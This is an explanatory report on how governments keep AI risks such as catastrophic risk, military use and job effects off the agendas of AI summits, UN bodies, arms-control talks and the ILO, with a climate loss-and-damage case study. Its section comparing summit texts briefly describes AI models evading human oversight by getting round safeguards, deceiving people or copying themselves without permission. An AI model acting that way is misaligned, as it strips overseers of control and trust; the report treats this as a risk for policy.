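# What happens to AI risks left off official negotiating agendas

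## What are the main AI negotiations, and who decides what they discuss?

Governments, alone or with others, discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several forums, meaning standing or repeated meetings. No single body coordinates them. The best known is a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Diplomats also negotiate about AI at the United Nations, in arms-control talks in Geneva and at conferences on its military use, while the International Labour Organization deals with its effects on work. Each forum has an agenda, the list of subjects it formally takes up. Some also have a mandate, a text that fixes what the forum may discuss and produce.

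Agenda exclusion, which is sometimes deliberate, means barring a subject from a forum's formal work, omitting it, giving it a minor place or weakening the text on it. Since 2023 governments have done this, in one forum or another, to catastrophic risk (the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control), to the military use of AI, and to its effects on jobs and working conditions. How hard it is to bring a subject back depends largely on who controls the agenda.

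### The AI summits

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the Bletchley meeting to draw attention to the rapid development of AI and its safety risks, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper for the Swiss cabinet by the foreign ministry, EDA. The paper adds that the Paris meeting, unlike those in Bletchley and Seoul, did not centre on risks and safety. The endorsement counts below come from *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and, for New Delhi, from Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The dates and motto for Geneva come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office, BAKOM.

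| Date | Host | Stated theme | Endorsements | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Safety | 29 | Bletchley Declaration; an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 11 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies |
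| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | Action | 61 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Impact | 91 or 92 | Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | none yet | still open |

The endorsement totals count both states and bodies such as the European Union, so Bletchley's 29 are 28 countries and the EU. Seoul's 11 endorsed only the leaders' declaration; ministers from the wider Bletchley group met on a separate day. Brookings wrote that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations" in New Delhi, which could mean 91 or 92 in all. All four declarations are political statements and are not legally binding.

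In the Seoul commitments, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are their policies on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they find them.

### How a host makes an agenda

The summits have no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, which in other forums prepares meetings and keeps track of promises. The host does that work and decides the subjects. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities.

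Switzerland's path to hosting the 2027 summit shows how a host is chosen and a theme is set. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, expressed interest at the Paris summit, according to BAKOM. In January 2026 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, confirmed that it intended to host but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host next, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council (2026) set the summit's strategic direction at one of its own meetings, so foreign governments, which had a say in who would host, had no vote on the theme.

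The host also chooses the guests, which affects what they can agree on. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment. India opened its summit to 300,000 people. A government that dislikes the resulting text can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, but it cannot stop the host from publishing the text with the other signatories' names.

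Host control gives a prime minister a reason to invest effort in a summit, and Velasco and colleagues credit this flexibility with winning high-level attention for the first two meetings. But it also reduces continuity, because each new host can drop a subject that the previous one put at the centre.

### Proposals for taking the agenda out of one government's hands

Velasco and colleagues compare four ways of setting the summits' agenda:

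- The host decides alone, which is the present system.
- Parallel workstreams, for example of businesses or civil-society groups, develop their own agendas and feed them into the main talks. The G20 group of large economies works partly like this.
- Three successive hosts agree on a shared programme of about 18 months, a method borrowed from the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. Each host still picks its own priorities within that programme.
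- An international steering committee sets long-term priorities and checks that each summit keeps to them.

The memo's summary tables recommend the shared programme of three hosts, but its detailed discussion gives the agenda on advanced AI to a steering committee of leading AI countries. The two can be combined, as Velasco and colleagues point out, but they distribute power differently. Three like-minded hosts could agree to drop a subject, while a committee that included both the United States and China would find it harder to drop or add one.

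Scope is a separate choice, and the memo sets out three options. The narrowest covers only the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones today. Bletchley came close to this. A middle option adds the benefits of such systems, as Seoul did. The widest includes AI questions that have little to do with the most capable models, as Paris did with tracks on the future of work and on culture. Catastrophic risk is most secure on the agenda under the narrow option, while jobs are discussed only under the wide one, so changing the scope can bring in one contested risk and push another to the margin. The memo does not mention military use in any of the three options.

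Velasco and colleagues want advanced AI to remain the summits' core focus. Their main argument is that other forums, including the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, deal with AI broadly and none specialises in the most capable systems. If the summits drop that subject, no other forum picks it up by default. They add that a clear scope helps governments make progress, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Only a handful of companies build advanced AI, so a small group can reach agreements that matter. A wider scope would bring in far more technology firms and draw the summits into disputes such as the one over social media.

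They propose two tracks to answer the charge of exclusivity. The first, on advanced AI, would be limited to a core group of countries, with the leading companies as observers. The second, on uses of AI in the public interest, would be open to many more countries, and the host would set its agenda. They concede that a focus on advanced AI can look too negative and may divide the field artificially, and that a small club may draw complaints that rich countries are deciding for everyone.

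The case is reasonable, but it rests on two summits, one that the British government hosted and another that it helped to organise. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, led Britain's preparations for Bletchley. The argument about the gap doesn't depend on that record. The claim that narrow focus produced the early results is weaker, because the first meetings were also new and had determined heads of government behind them. The memo itself allows for the leaders' role.

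Later hosts have not followed the memo's advice. Under its proposal, only members of the core group could bid to host, and Switzerland is not on its tentative list of sixteen members.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre. BAKOM gives it two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its Delegate to lead the preparations. The Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost around CHF 6 million and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. Before the summit, businesses, researchers and civil society will be able to comment at a series of "Road to Geneva" events. In New Delhi, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build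 on the outcomes of all four earlier summits and listed many other UN and OECD platforms that he hoped to bring together (*From New Delhi to Geneva*).

The plan therefore covers safety, but its wording concerns how people use AI, while the debate on catastrophic risk is largely about what the most capable models can do and how companies develop them. In his own remarks, Rösti has emphasised business. At a forum in Bern in September 2026, he said the summit's most important aim was to present Switzerland as the best place to invest in AI projects, as reported in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Two months earlier he had welcomed international governance of AI as long as it stayed "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

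Because the host decides the agenda, pressure to change it has come through the Swiss parliament. Members of the lower house from every parliamentary group asked for global AI risks to be central to the summit, as Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October. A motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories would go further and instruct the government to use the summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement on the severe risks of especially capable AI. The government opposed the motion in November but shared part of its concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Under Swiss rules, both chambers can still pass a motion that the government opposes. BAKOM describes the summit's framework as open enough to include new developments, so the programme could still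 change before June 2027.

### The United Nations: a mandate negotiated line by line

The UN has two new AI bodies, both of which grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all member states, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but do not prescribe policy.

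No host could have written the terms of these bodies alone. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the founding resolution, circulating successive drafts and taking requests for changes from delegations until the General Assembly adopted the text in August 2025. A single country cannot veto such a resolution, because the Assembly can vote. But diplomats prefer a text that nobody opposes, so a determined minority can often get a phrase removed or inserted in exchange for not objecting. Once the Assembly has adopted a mandate, the people who run the meetings can choose what to stress and whom to invite to speak, but they cannot add a subject that the mandate excludes.

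### Arms control, military AI and labour

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Since 2014, its member states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. One state can therefore block a new subject, the wording of a mandate, or the final report. Keeping a subject on the agenda is comparatively easy, since members can keep renewing a mandate to talk. The consensus rule is the biggest obstacle when some members want the talks to produce a treaty.

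The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) avoid that obstacle by seeking only voluntary commitments. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024 and Spain the third in 2026. As at the AI summits, the host steers the programme and proposes a non-binding text, which governments can decline to endorse.

Governments share control of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency founded in 1919, with employers and workers. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and all of them vote. The conference can adopt conventions, which are treaties that legally bind the states that ratify them, by a two-thirds majority. A Governing Body, half of it governments and half employers and workers, decides what the conference will discuss. This gives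 trade unions votes on the agenda, which they have in no other forum covered here.

### Degrees of exclusion

The strictest way to keep a risk off an agenda is to exclude it in the body's mandate. The General Assembly limited the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to the "non-military domain", so neither can take up weapons unless the Assembly changes their mandates.

Governments can also leave out a subject when no rule requires them to. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, does not cover military use.

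In other cases, a subject is still discussed but given a minor place. In Paris, some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with the risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control, while the leaders talked mainly about investment and innovation. CSIS found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. Governments can also keep a subject in the main text but weaken the wording. The Delhi Declaration still refers to secure and trustworthy AI, but Brookings noted that it describes cooperation as "voluntary" and "non-binding".

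The mildest way to exclude a subject, at least on its face, is to assign it to another body. The signatories in Paris agreed to create a network of observatories to study how AI affects job markets. Whether this counts as exclusion depends on the powers of the new body. The ILO can turn a concern about work into a treaty, whereas a network of observatories can only collect evidence that a body with a mandate may or may not use.

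Governments can also undo some of these degrees more easily than others. The next host of an AI summit can restore an absent or marginal subject by announcing a new theme, without anyone's permission. A government can remove a clause from a UN mandate only by persuading most of the membership, including the states that wanted the clause.

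## Why are contested risks left off, and how can delay be told from redirection?

Later events often show whether a government's stated reason for leaving a risk off an agenda was plausible. They can rule a reason out more easily than they can confirm one, because negotiators usually have more than one motive and tend to state the most presentable.

### Reasons for exclusion

One reason to leave a contested risk off the agenda is to keep a reluctant state in the negotiations. Stricter treaties tend to attract fewer members, and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the Paris climate agreement of 2015 as an example of this trade-off. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they settled for a system of national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could approve alone. The United States joined,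 left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the weaker terms applied to the other members throughout.

Playing down safety at the Paris AI summit did not persuade the United States to sign. It did endorse the voluntary wording at the New Delhi summit, but the two meetings differed in many other ways, so the wording may not be the reason.

Negotiators also drop subjects to reach agreement on the rest. Velasco and colleagues argue for a narrow summit scope on these grounds. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar approach to military AI, in which governments would split the subject into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could accept at least some of them. This reason for dropping subjects holds up if somebody then starts work on them.

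If a risk is left off because of the host's economic interests, it should be added or dropped as the host changes, regardless of the evidence about it. The change in agenda from Bletchley to Paris fits this. The American presidency also changed hands three weeks before the Paris summit, but France had already announced its themes in 2024.

Some governments sincerely doubt that a risk is real. They should be willing to support research and to accept obligations that take effect only if the danger materialises. Governments have gone some way towards supporting research on AI by setting up the UN's Scientific Panel. A government that refuses even conditional obligations probably has another objection, such as cost.

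Division of labour is a good reason to leave a risk off an agenda if another body has a mandate for it, includes the states that matter and is doing the work. Even then, problems can arise at the boundary between the two bodies. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as replacements for the chemicals they were phasing out. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, as Cihon and colleagues point out, but the Protocol was about ozone. Its members did not agree to phase them down until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment.

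The least visible reason is power. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued that people can use power to keep a question from becoming a dispute, so that only questions that are safe for them come up for decision. Their colleagues had studied power mainly by looking at who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz later called this practice nondecision-making. It can happen without a secret meeting or anyone barring a subject. According to Cihon and colleagues, for example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

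Bachrach and Baratz's idea that power can keep issues off an agenda is hard to test because the evidence is something that did not happen. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objected that they fail to separate covert control by particular people from a bias built into the way a community works. Covert control leaves evidence that somebody raised the subject and somebody else used a procedure to stop it. Built-in bias shows up only in comparison with a forum that has different members or rules. For AI's effects on jobs, the ILO offers that comparison because trade unions vote there.

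### Taking the subject elsewhere

A government that loses an argument over the agenda can keep arguing, walk out or try another forum. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, studied coalitions that try another forum. They distinguish "regime shifting", in which the coalition moves to an existing institution, from "competitive regime creation", in which it builds a new one. Both are kinds of forum shifting.

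Morse and Keohane describe the steps that lead to such a move. A coalition of states, sometimes with campaign groups or companies, tries to change an institution from inside and fails. If it has nowhere else to go, nothing changes. If it does, its threat to leave should normally persuade the other members to adjust the rules, and nobody needs to move. Open rivalry becomes possible when the other members don't believe the threat, or when they believe it but a "veto player" blocks the change. Every member is a veto player in a forum with a consensus rule, so arms-control talks are a likely place for coalitions to leave.

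Their cases show that the outcome depends heavily on who moves an issue to another forum. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. At the World Intellectual Property Organization each country had one vote, and developing countries wanted weaker rules, so the United States and its allies took the subject into the world trade talks. Developing countries accepted the move because they feared exclusion from the new trading system. The talks produced the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which members can enforce through the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure.

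The International Renewable Energy Agency had less powerful founders. Germany, backed by Denmark and Spain, thought the International Energy Agency paid too much attention to fossil fuels. In January 2009, 75 states signed the founding treaty of a separate agency for renewable energy, despite strong resistance from the International Energy Agency's secretariat and the United States. Four years later, well over 100 states had signed, including the United States, and the International Energy Agency had become more positive about renewable energy.

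A body can also neglect a subject after taking it over. The World Health Organization (WHO) first resisted an international initiative on children's vaccines, then absorbed it, gave priority to its own programmes and in 1999 announced that it would close the initiative down. In 2000 supporters of the vaccine work, with money from the Gates Foundation, helped create GAVI, an alliance outside the WHO. Serious work on a subject can therefore begin years after a body accepts it.

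Morse and Keohane also count the landmine ban treaty, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW. They describe such challenges without offering a theory to explain them, and they note that some collapse without lasting effect. A coalition of weak states may manage only a symbolic protest, though protest can change opinions over time.

### How a costly move can revive cooperation

Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, try to explain when such a move helps. They start from a deadlock between the defenders of an institution's rules and challengers who gain less from those rules. The defenders cannot tell how determined the challengers are, because complaining is easy for serious and bluffing challengers alike. The defenders may therefore refuse a compromise that both sides would have preferred to a split.

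Building or using a rival institution takes money and political capital, and few other states may follow the challengers. It also produces two conflicting sets of rules, which makes it harder for every state to predict what the others will do. Only a determined group would accept these drawbacks, so the defenders learn that the challengers are determined, which they could not learn from the complaints. They also learn that the challengers still want common rules, since they chose another multilateral body over acting alone.

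In the model, each outcome is a point on a plane, with one axis measuring how far the challengers adjust their behaviour and the other how far the defenders adjust theirs. Each side wants to adjust only a little and wants the other to adjust a great deal. An outcome's value to each side is minus its distance from that side's ideal point, and the challengers lose a further fixed amount *c* if they set up a rival.

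In an invented example, challengers and defenders can each adjust by 0 to 10, and each side would ideally adjust by 2 while the other adjusts by 10. After a split, each side adjusts only by the 2 it prefers.

| Outcome | Point | Challengers' distance from ideal | Defenders' distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original institution, tilted towards the defenders | (7, 5) | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Two rival institutions | (2, 2) | 8.0, plus *c* | 8.0 |
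| Later compromise | (6, 6) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Faude and Parizek's first proposition is that both sides lose from the split at first, unless the original rules were extremely lopsided, in which case the challengers gain at once. After the split, both sides do better by compromising. The challengers end up better off than under the original rules, leaving *c* aside, and the defenders end up worse off. If the defenders had believed the threat, they could have avoided the split by making a smaller concession earlier.

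The compromise takes time because each side wants the rules aligned on its own terms, even though both lose more the longer it takes. Faude and Parizek expect the two sides to make small concessions in turn, after which the two institutions either govern the subject together or divide it between them.

Their example of joint governance is development finance. A 2010 reform of the World Bank raised the voting share of developing and transition countries from 42.6 to 47.19 per cent, which did not satisfy China. In October 2014 China and 21 other Asian states agreed to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016 with 57 members despite a US campaign against joining. The founders modelled the new bank's rules on the World Bank's, although many observers had feared that the two banks would compete by lowering their environmental and social standards. By July 2019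 the new bank had financed 55 per cent of its approved projects jointly with other development banks.

Faude and Parizek concede that the new bank adjusted more than the old one, and that its early compatibility weakened the signal. Another difficulty is that China had wanted more votes in the World Bank, while the accommodation they describe consists of joint projects and shared standards.

Trade in genetically modified organisms is their example of a divided subject. WTO rules let a state restrict such imports only if it had scientific proof of harm or based the restriction on international standards, which suited exporters led by the United States. The European Union and other importers wanted to restrict them as a precaution. They could not change the WTO's rules, so they turned to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity and in 2000 obtained the Cartagena Protocol, which allows precautionary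 limits. For some years the two sets of rules contradicted each other.

Faude and Parizek see accommodation on both sides. The Protocol's negotiators exempted a considerable part of the trade from its main procedure, and in 2006 a WTO panel accepted that states may take precautions when the science is inconclusive. Their reading of the ruling is generous, because the same panel found that the EU had broken WTO rules by delaying approvals.

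Faude and Parizek acknowledge that their argument holds only under demanding conditions. The original institution must benefit the two groups unevenly. The groups must be about equally powerful, and each must be able to act together. The deadlock must come from doubt about the challengers' resolve, and both groups must be willing to trade concessions afterwards. A dispute over AI between small states and the United States or China would not meet the condition of equal power.

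### Forum shopping by strong states

Strong states can change forums too, and they are better at it. Most of the successful examples that Cihon and colleagues found in earlier research were American-led. They use the term "forum shopping" broadly, for any choice of where and how to engage, including moving to a new venue or working in several at once. A government may even deliberately choose a weak forum to satisfy voters who want something done. Small states and civil-society groups lack the resources to attend every meeting, so adding forums can shut them out. Companies also choose among forums. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms had joined an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

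Cihon and colleagues leave the net effect of forum shopping open and do not conclude that one central body would be better. A small group of like-minded states can move faster, and activists' threats to leave a slow forum may speed it up. A single institution can also fail badly or fall under the influence of the industry it is supposed to regulate.

When several forums do the same job and none ranks above the others, a state can pick whichever requires the least of it. This is harder where one body leads, as the Financial Stability Board does among the committees that set financial standards, or where each body has its own task. No body leads the AI forums. The CCW and the ILO have their own tasks, but the AI summits, the OECD and the UN's Global Dialogue overlap a good deal.

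The optimistic and pessimistic accounts mostly concern different situations. Faude and Parizek consider two groups of similar strength, while Cihon and colleagues worry about what the strongest states do to everyone else. Judging a particular move requires knowing who made it and whether the states and companies that matter followed.

### Five facts to record for each case

Two definitions are necessary first. Redirection means that another forum, a legislature, a court or a company takes up the risk that the first forum left out. Delay is a period in which no forum that includes the decisive actors works on rules for the risk. Five facts show which has happened:

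1. The date of exclusion. This is the day on which governments or a host settled the text or programme without the risk, which may be much later than the day on which somebody proposed including it.
2. The date on which another body took the risk up. A mandate, a court case, a bill or a published company policy counts, but a speech does not.
3. Whether the decisive states and companies take part there. An actor is decisive if rules that did not cover it would leave most of the risk in place.
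4. The legal force of the result, which may be a treaty, a statute, a political declaration or a voluntary promise.
5. Whether the risk returned to the first forum, when, and in what form.

Redirection and delay can happen together. A coalition may take a subject to a new forum within months while the decisive states stay away for decades. In that case the subject is still delayed, however active the new forum is.

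### Why slow progress proves little

Even a complete record cannot show that leaving a subject off the agenda delayed it. Governments tend to leave off the subjects they disagree on most, and those would probably have moved slowly on any agenda. Excluded subjects will therefore tend to move more slowly than included ones, even if exclusion has no effect.

The cases that look like successes are also a selected group. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has shown that campaign groups choose which causes to adopt, so the risks that reappear elsewhere are not a random sample of those left out. Researchers then study the moves that had some success. Faude and Parizek drew their two cases from disputes in which the challengers had already gone to a second institution, and they describe the case studies as a plausibility check rather than a rigorous test.

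Some comparisons make it easier to tell delay from redirection. If governments were close to agreement when they dropped a subject, the decision is more likely to have caused delay than if the proposal had little support. Comparing the subject with an equally disputed one that stayed on an agenda, as autonomous weapons have at the CCW, also helps, as does following one subject through two forums at once.

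### Loss and damage in the climate talks

The record of the climate talks covers more than thirty years. It includes a long dispute about who should pay for "loss and damage", the negotiators' term for harm from climate change, such as land lost to the sea.

In December 1991, while governments were drafting the UN climate convention, Vanuatu submitted a proposal for the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Under the proposal, *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991), industrialised countries would pay into an international pool to compensate low-lying developing countries. Half of the total would be split by the payers' national product and half by their carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody would pay for at least ten years, and then only once sea-level rise had reached an agreed figure. A government whose only objection was doubt about the science therefore risked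 little by agreeing in principle, although the trigger figures were still blank.

A working document of the United Nations (1991) included the scheme as an annex in square brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed. According to United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, it stayed in the draft until the last negotiating session, in New York in May 1992, when negotiators removed every annex on matters of substance. They had too little time to settle the details before the Rio summit that June, and some countries thought the convention should not contain detailed mechanisms. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a deadline helps whoever wants a text removed. Article 4.8 of the convention still obliges its parties to give "full consideration" to what vulnerable countries need, including insurance.

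The exclusion therefore dates from 1992, and little happened for years. In a 2002 submission, AOSIS noted that the convention still had no insurance mechanism. Governments returned to the subject in December 2007, when they adopted the Bali Action Plan, which called for ways to address loss and damage in vulnerable developing countries. A year later, AOSIS responded with its *Proposal for Multi-Window Mechanism to address Loss and Damage* (2008).

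In November 2013 governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism to share knowledge and coordinate work on loss and damage, but gave it no fund to pay for the harm. In December 2015 they made loss and damage the subject of Article 8 of the Paris Agreement. The United States and other rich countries insisted that the accompanying decision include a statement that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". At the Sharm el-Sheikh conference in November 2022, governments put funding for loss and damage on the formal agenda, on the understanding that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation. They then agreed to create a fund, which relies on voluntary contributions.

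Vanuatu meanwhile took the question of responsibility to the International Court of Justice. At its initiative, the UN General Assembly requested an opinion in March 2023, and the Court gave one on 23 July 2025. The Court held unanimously that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe compensation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. It also held that the ordinary rules on state responsibility apply to loss and damage, so the Paris decision had not exempted the subject from them.

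Payment and liability need separate entries in the record, because governments excluded them at different times and only payment came back.

| | Payment for loss and damage | Liability for loss and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Date of exclusion | May 1992 | December 2015 |
| Taken up elsewhere | 2007, by a Caribbean insurance pool for hurricanes and earthquakes | March 2023, when the General Assembly asked for the Court's opinion |
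| Decisive states take part | Only as donors; the Caribbean members pay premiums | Yes, in the hearings, where the United States and China argued their positions |
| Legal force | Insurance contracts, with no duty on large emitters | Advisory opinion, which is not binding |
| Return to the climate talks | December 2007 as a subject; November 2022 as a voluntary fund | Had not returned by July 2025 |

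The decisive states did not take up payment again for more than fifteen years, and they did not agree on a fund for thirty. The removal of the annex in 1992 probably caused only part of this delay. Rich countries were still refusing liability in 2015 and 2022, so they would hardly have accepted compulsory contributions in 1992, even with another month of negotiations. But the islands lost a written scheme that governments could have kept working on, and they had to start again with a new proposal in 2008.

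The islands also lacked the equal power that Faude and Parizek's argument requires, since a rival climate treaty without the large emitters would have achieved little. A court was a more practical alternative, and Morse and Keohane describe a case in which one worked. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation carrying out UN sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, because he had no chance to defend himself. The Security Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review sanctions listings and strengthened her powers in 2011. The European court could stop EU members from applying the sanctions. An advisory opinion gives the International Court of Justice no comparable power over the large emitters, so a change in the climate talks still depends on their consent.

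## What happened to catastrophic risk when the summits turned to growth?

Catastrophic risk disappeared from the AI summits in stages. Governments put it at the centre of the Bletchley meeting in 2023 and set themselves a deadline for work on it in Seoul in 2024. They made only a polite reference to that work in Paris in 2025, and left catastrophic risk out of the New Delhi declaration in 2026. By the end of 2026 the British, American and Chinese governments were discussing it again, but at the G20 and in bilateral meetings rather than at the summits.

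### Four texts compared

The Bletchley Declaration (AI Safety Summit, 2023), which both the United States and China signed, warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Somebody could misuse a model on purpose, or its developers could lose control of it because its behaviour did not match human intentions. The declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

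Governments made modest promises to build a shared scientific picture of the risks and develop policies at home, including safety tests and more transparency from companies. They did not define an unacceptable level of risk or agree what to do if a model reached it. Ministers told the UK Parliament that two practical projects started alongside the declaration: a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a British AI Safety Institute to test models.

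Six months later, ministers began to fill the gap. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They gave two examples. One was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

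A threshold makes a general worry testable. For example, evaluators might find that amateurs using a model get much further with a plan for making a toxin than amateurs using an ordinary search engine. If governments have agreed in advance how large a difference is unacceptable, the developer knows when it must add safeguards, and outsiders can check whether it did.

The ministers set no such figures in Seoul, but stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also planned to share test data and develop common testing guidelines through their safety institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the statement, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024), so the most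 specific text of the summit series already lacked the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

By July 2024, as France prepared for its turn as host, it had moved frontier risks down its list in favour of its own vision of AI governance, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, prepared a programme with five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Sessions on different themes ran in parallel, so delegates could not attend them all.

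In the final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety. They listed safety among the questions for a "global reflection" on governance, alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity. They did not mention severe harm, chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, thresholds or Bengio's scientific report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

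An early draft of the Paris summit statement was firmer than the final version. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quoted a draft sentence in which the participants "committed to a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises from the first two summits. In the final version they wrote "We note the voluntary commitments launched there", which gave nobody the job of asking companies and governments what they had done, as the draft would have. The final version also left out the network of AI safety institutes.

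American pressure explains less of this than one might expect. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says *The Times* reported on the summit's first day that Washington wanted no reference to existential risk, the environment or the UN. Yet the final statement mentions the UN and sustainability several times. It was also identical to a draft that the newsletter Transformer had leaked the week before, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Whenever Washington made its requests, France did not grant two of them, and it had lowered the priority of existential risk before the American election.

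The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) dropped what was left of catastrophic risk, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The closest it comes is a short part headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The endorsers called secure, trustworthy and robust AI the foundation of trust and of economic benefit, and added that a better understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognised a voluntary guidance note and the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects tools, benchmarks and good practice.

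In this passage, the endorsers treated security as a quality of a product, like the soundness of a bridge. They did not name anything an insecure system might do or anyone it might hurt. A government could follow the whole passage without ever testing whether a model helps people build weapons.

The official list of endorsers has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused the Paris text. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

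| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on a very large scale | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe", with two examples | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Named | Named, with warning signs | Absent | Absent |
| Thresholds | Absent | Proposals planned before Paris | Absent | Absent |
| Safety institutes | "Public sector capability" only | Joint work on testing | Absent | Absent |
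| Results of earlier summits | (first summit) | Acknowledged | "We note" | Absent |

### The argument over Paris

Transformer reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the leaked statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". He suspected that France was signalling to companies that it would put no obligations on them if they did business there.

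Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, made a more practical complaint. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French programme had no place for them to report back. Ó hÉigeartaigh described researchers and companies hastily booking hotel rooms around the city to present their work on security threats, while the organisers put the discussion of Bengio's report in a back room. The complaint holds whatever one thinks of extreme risks, because governments and companies had accepted deadlines and the host did not ask for the results when they were due.

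Bouverot's defence before the summit was that there was "no evidence" at the time of a risk that AI would escape human control. She attributed Bletchley's focus to the excitement that followed ChatGPT, and wanted governments to work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

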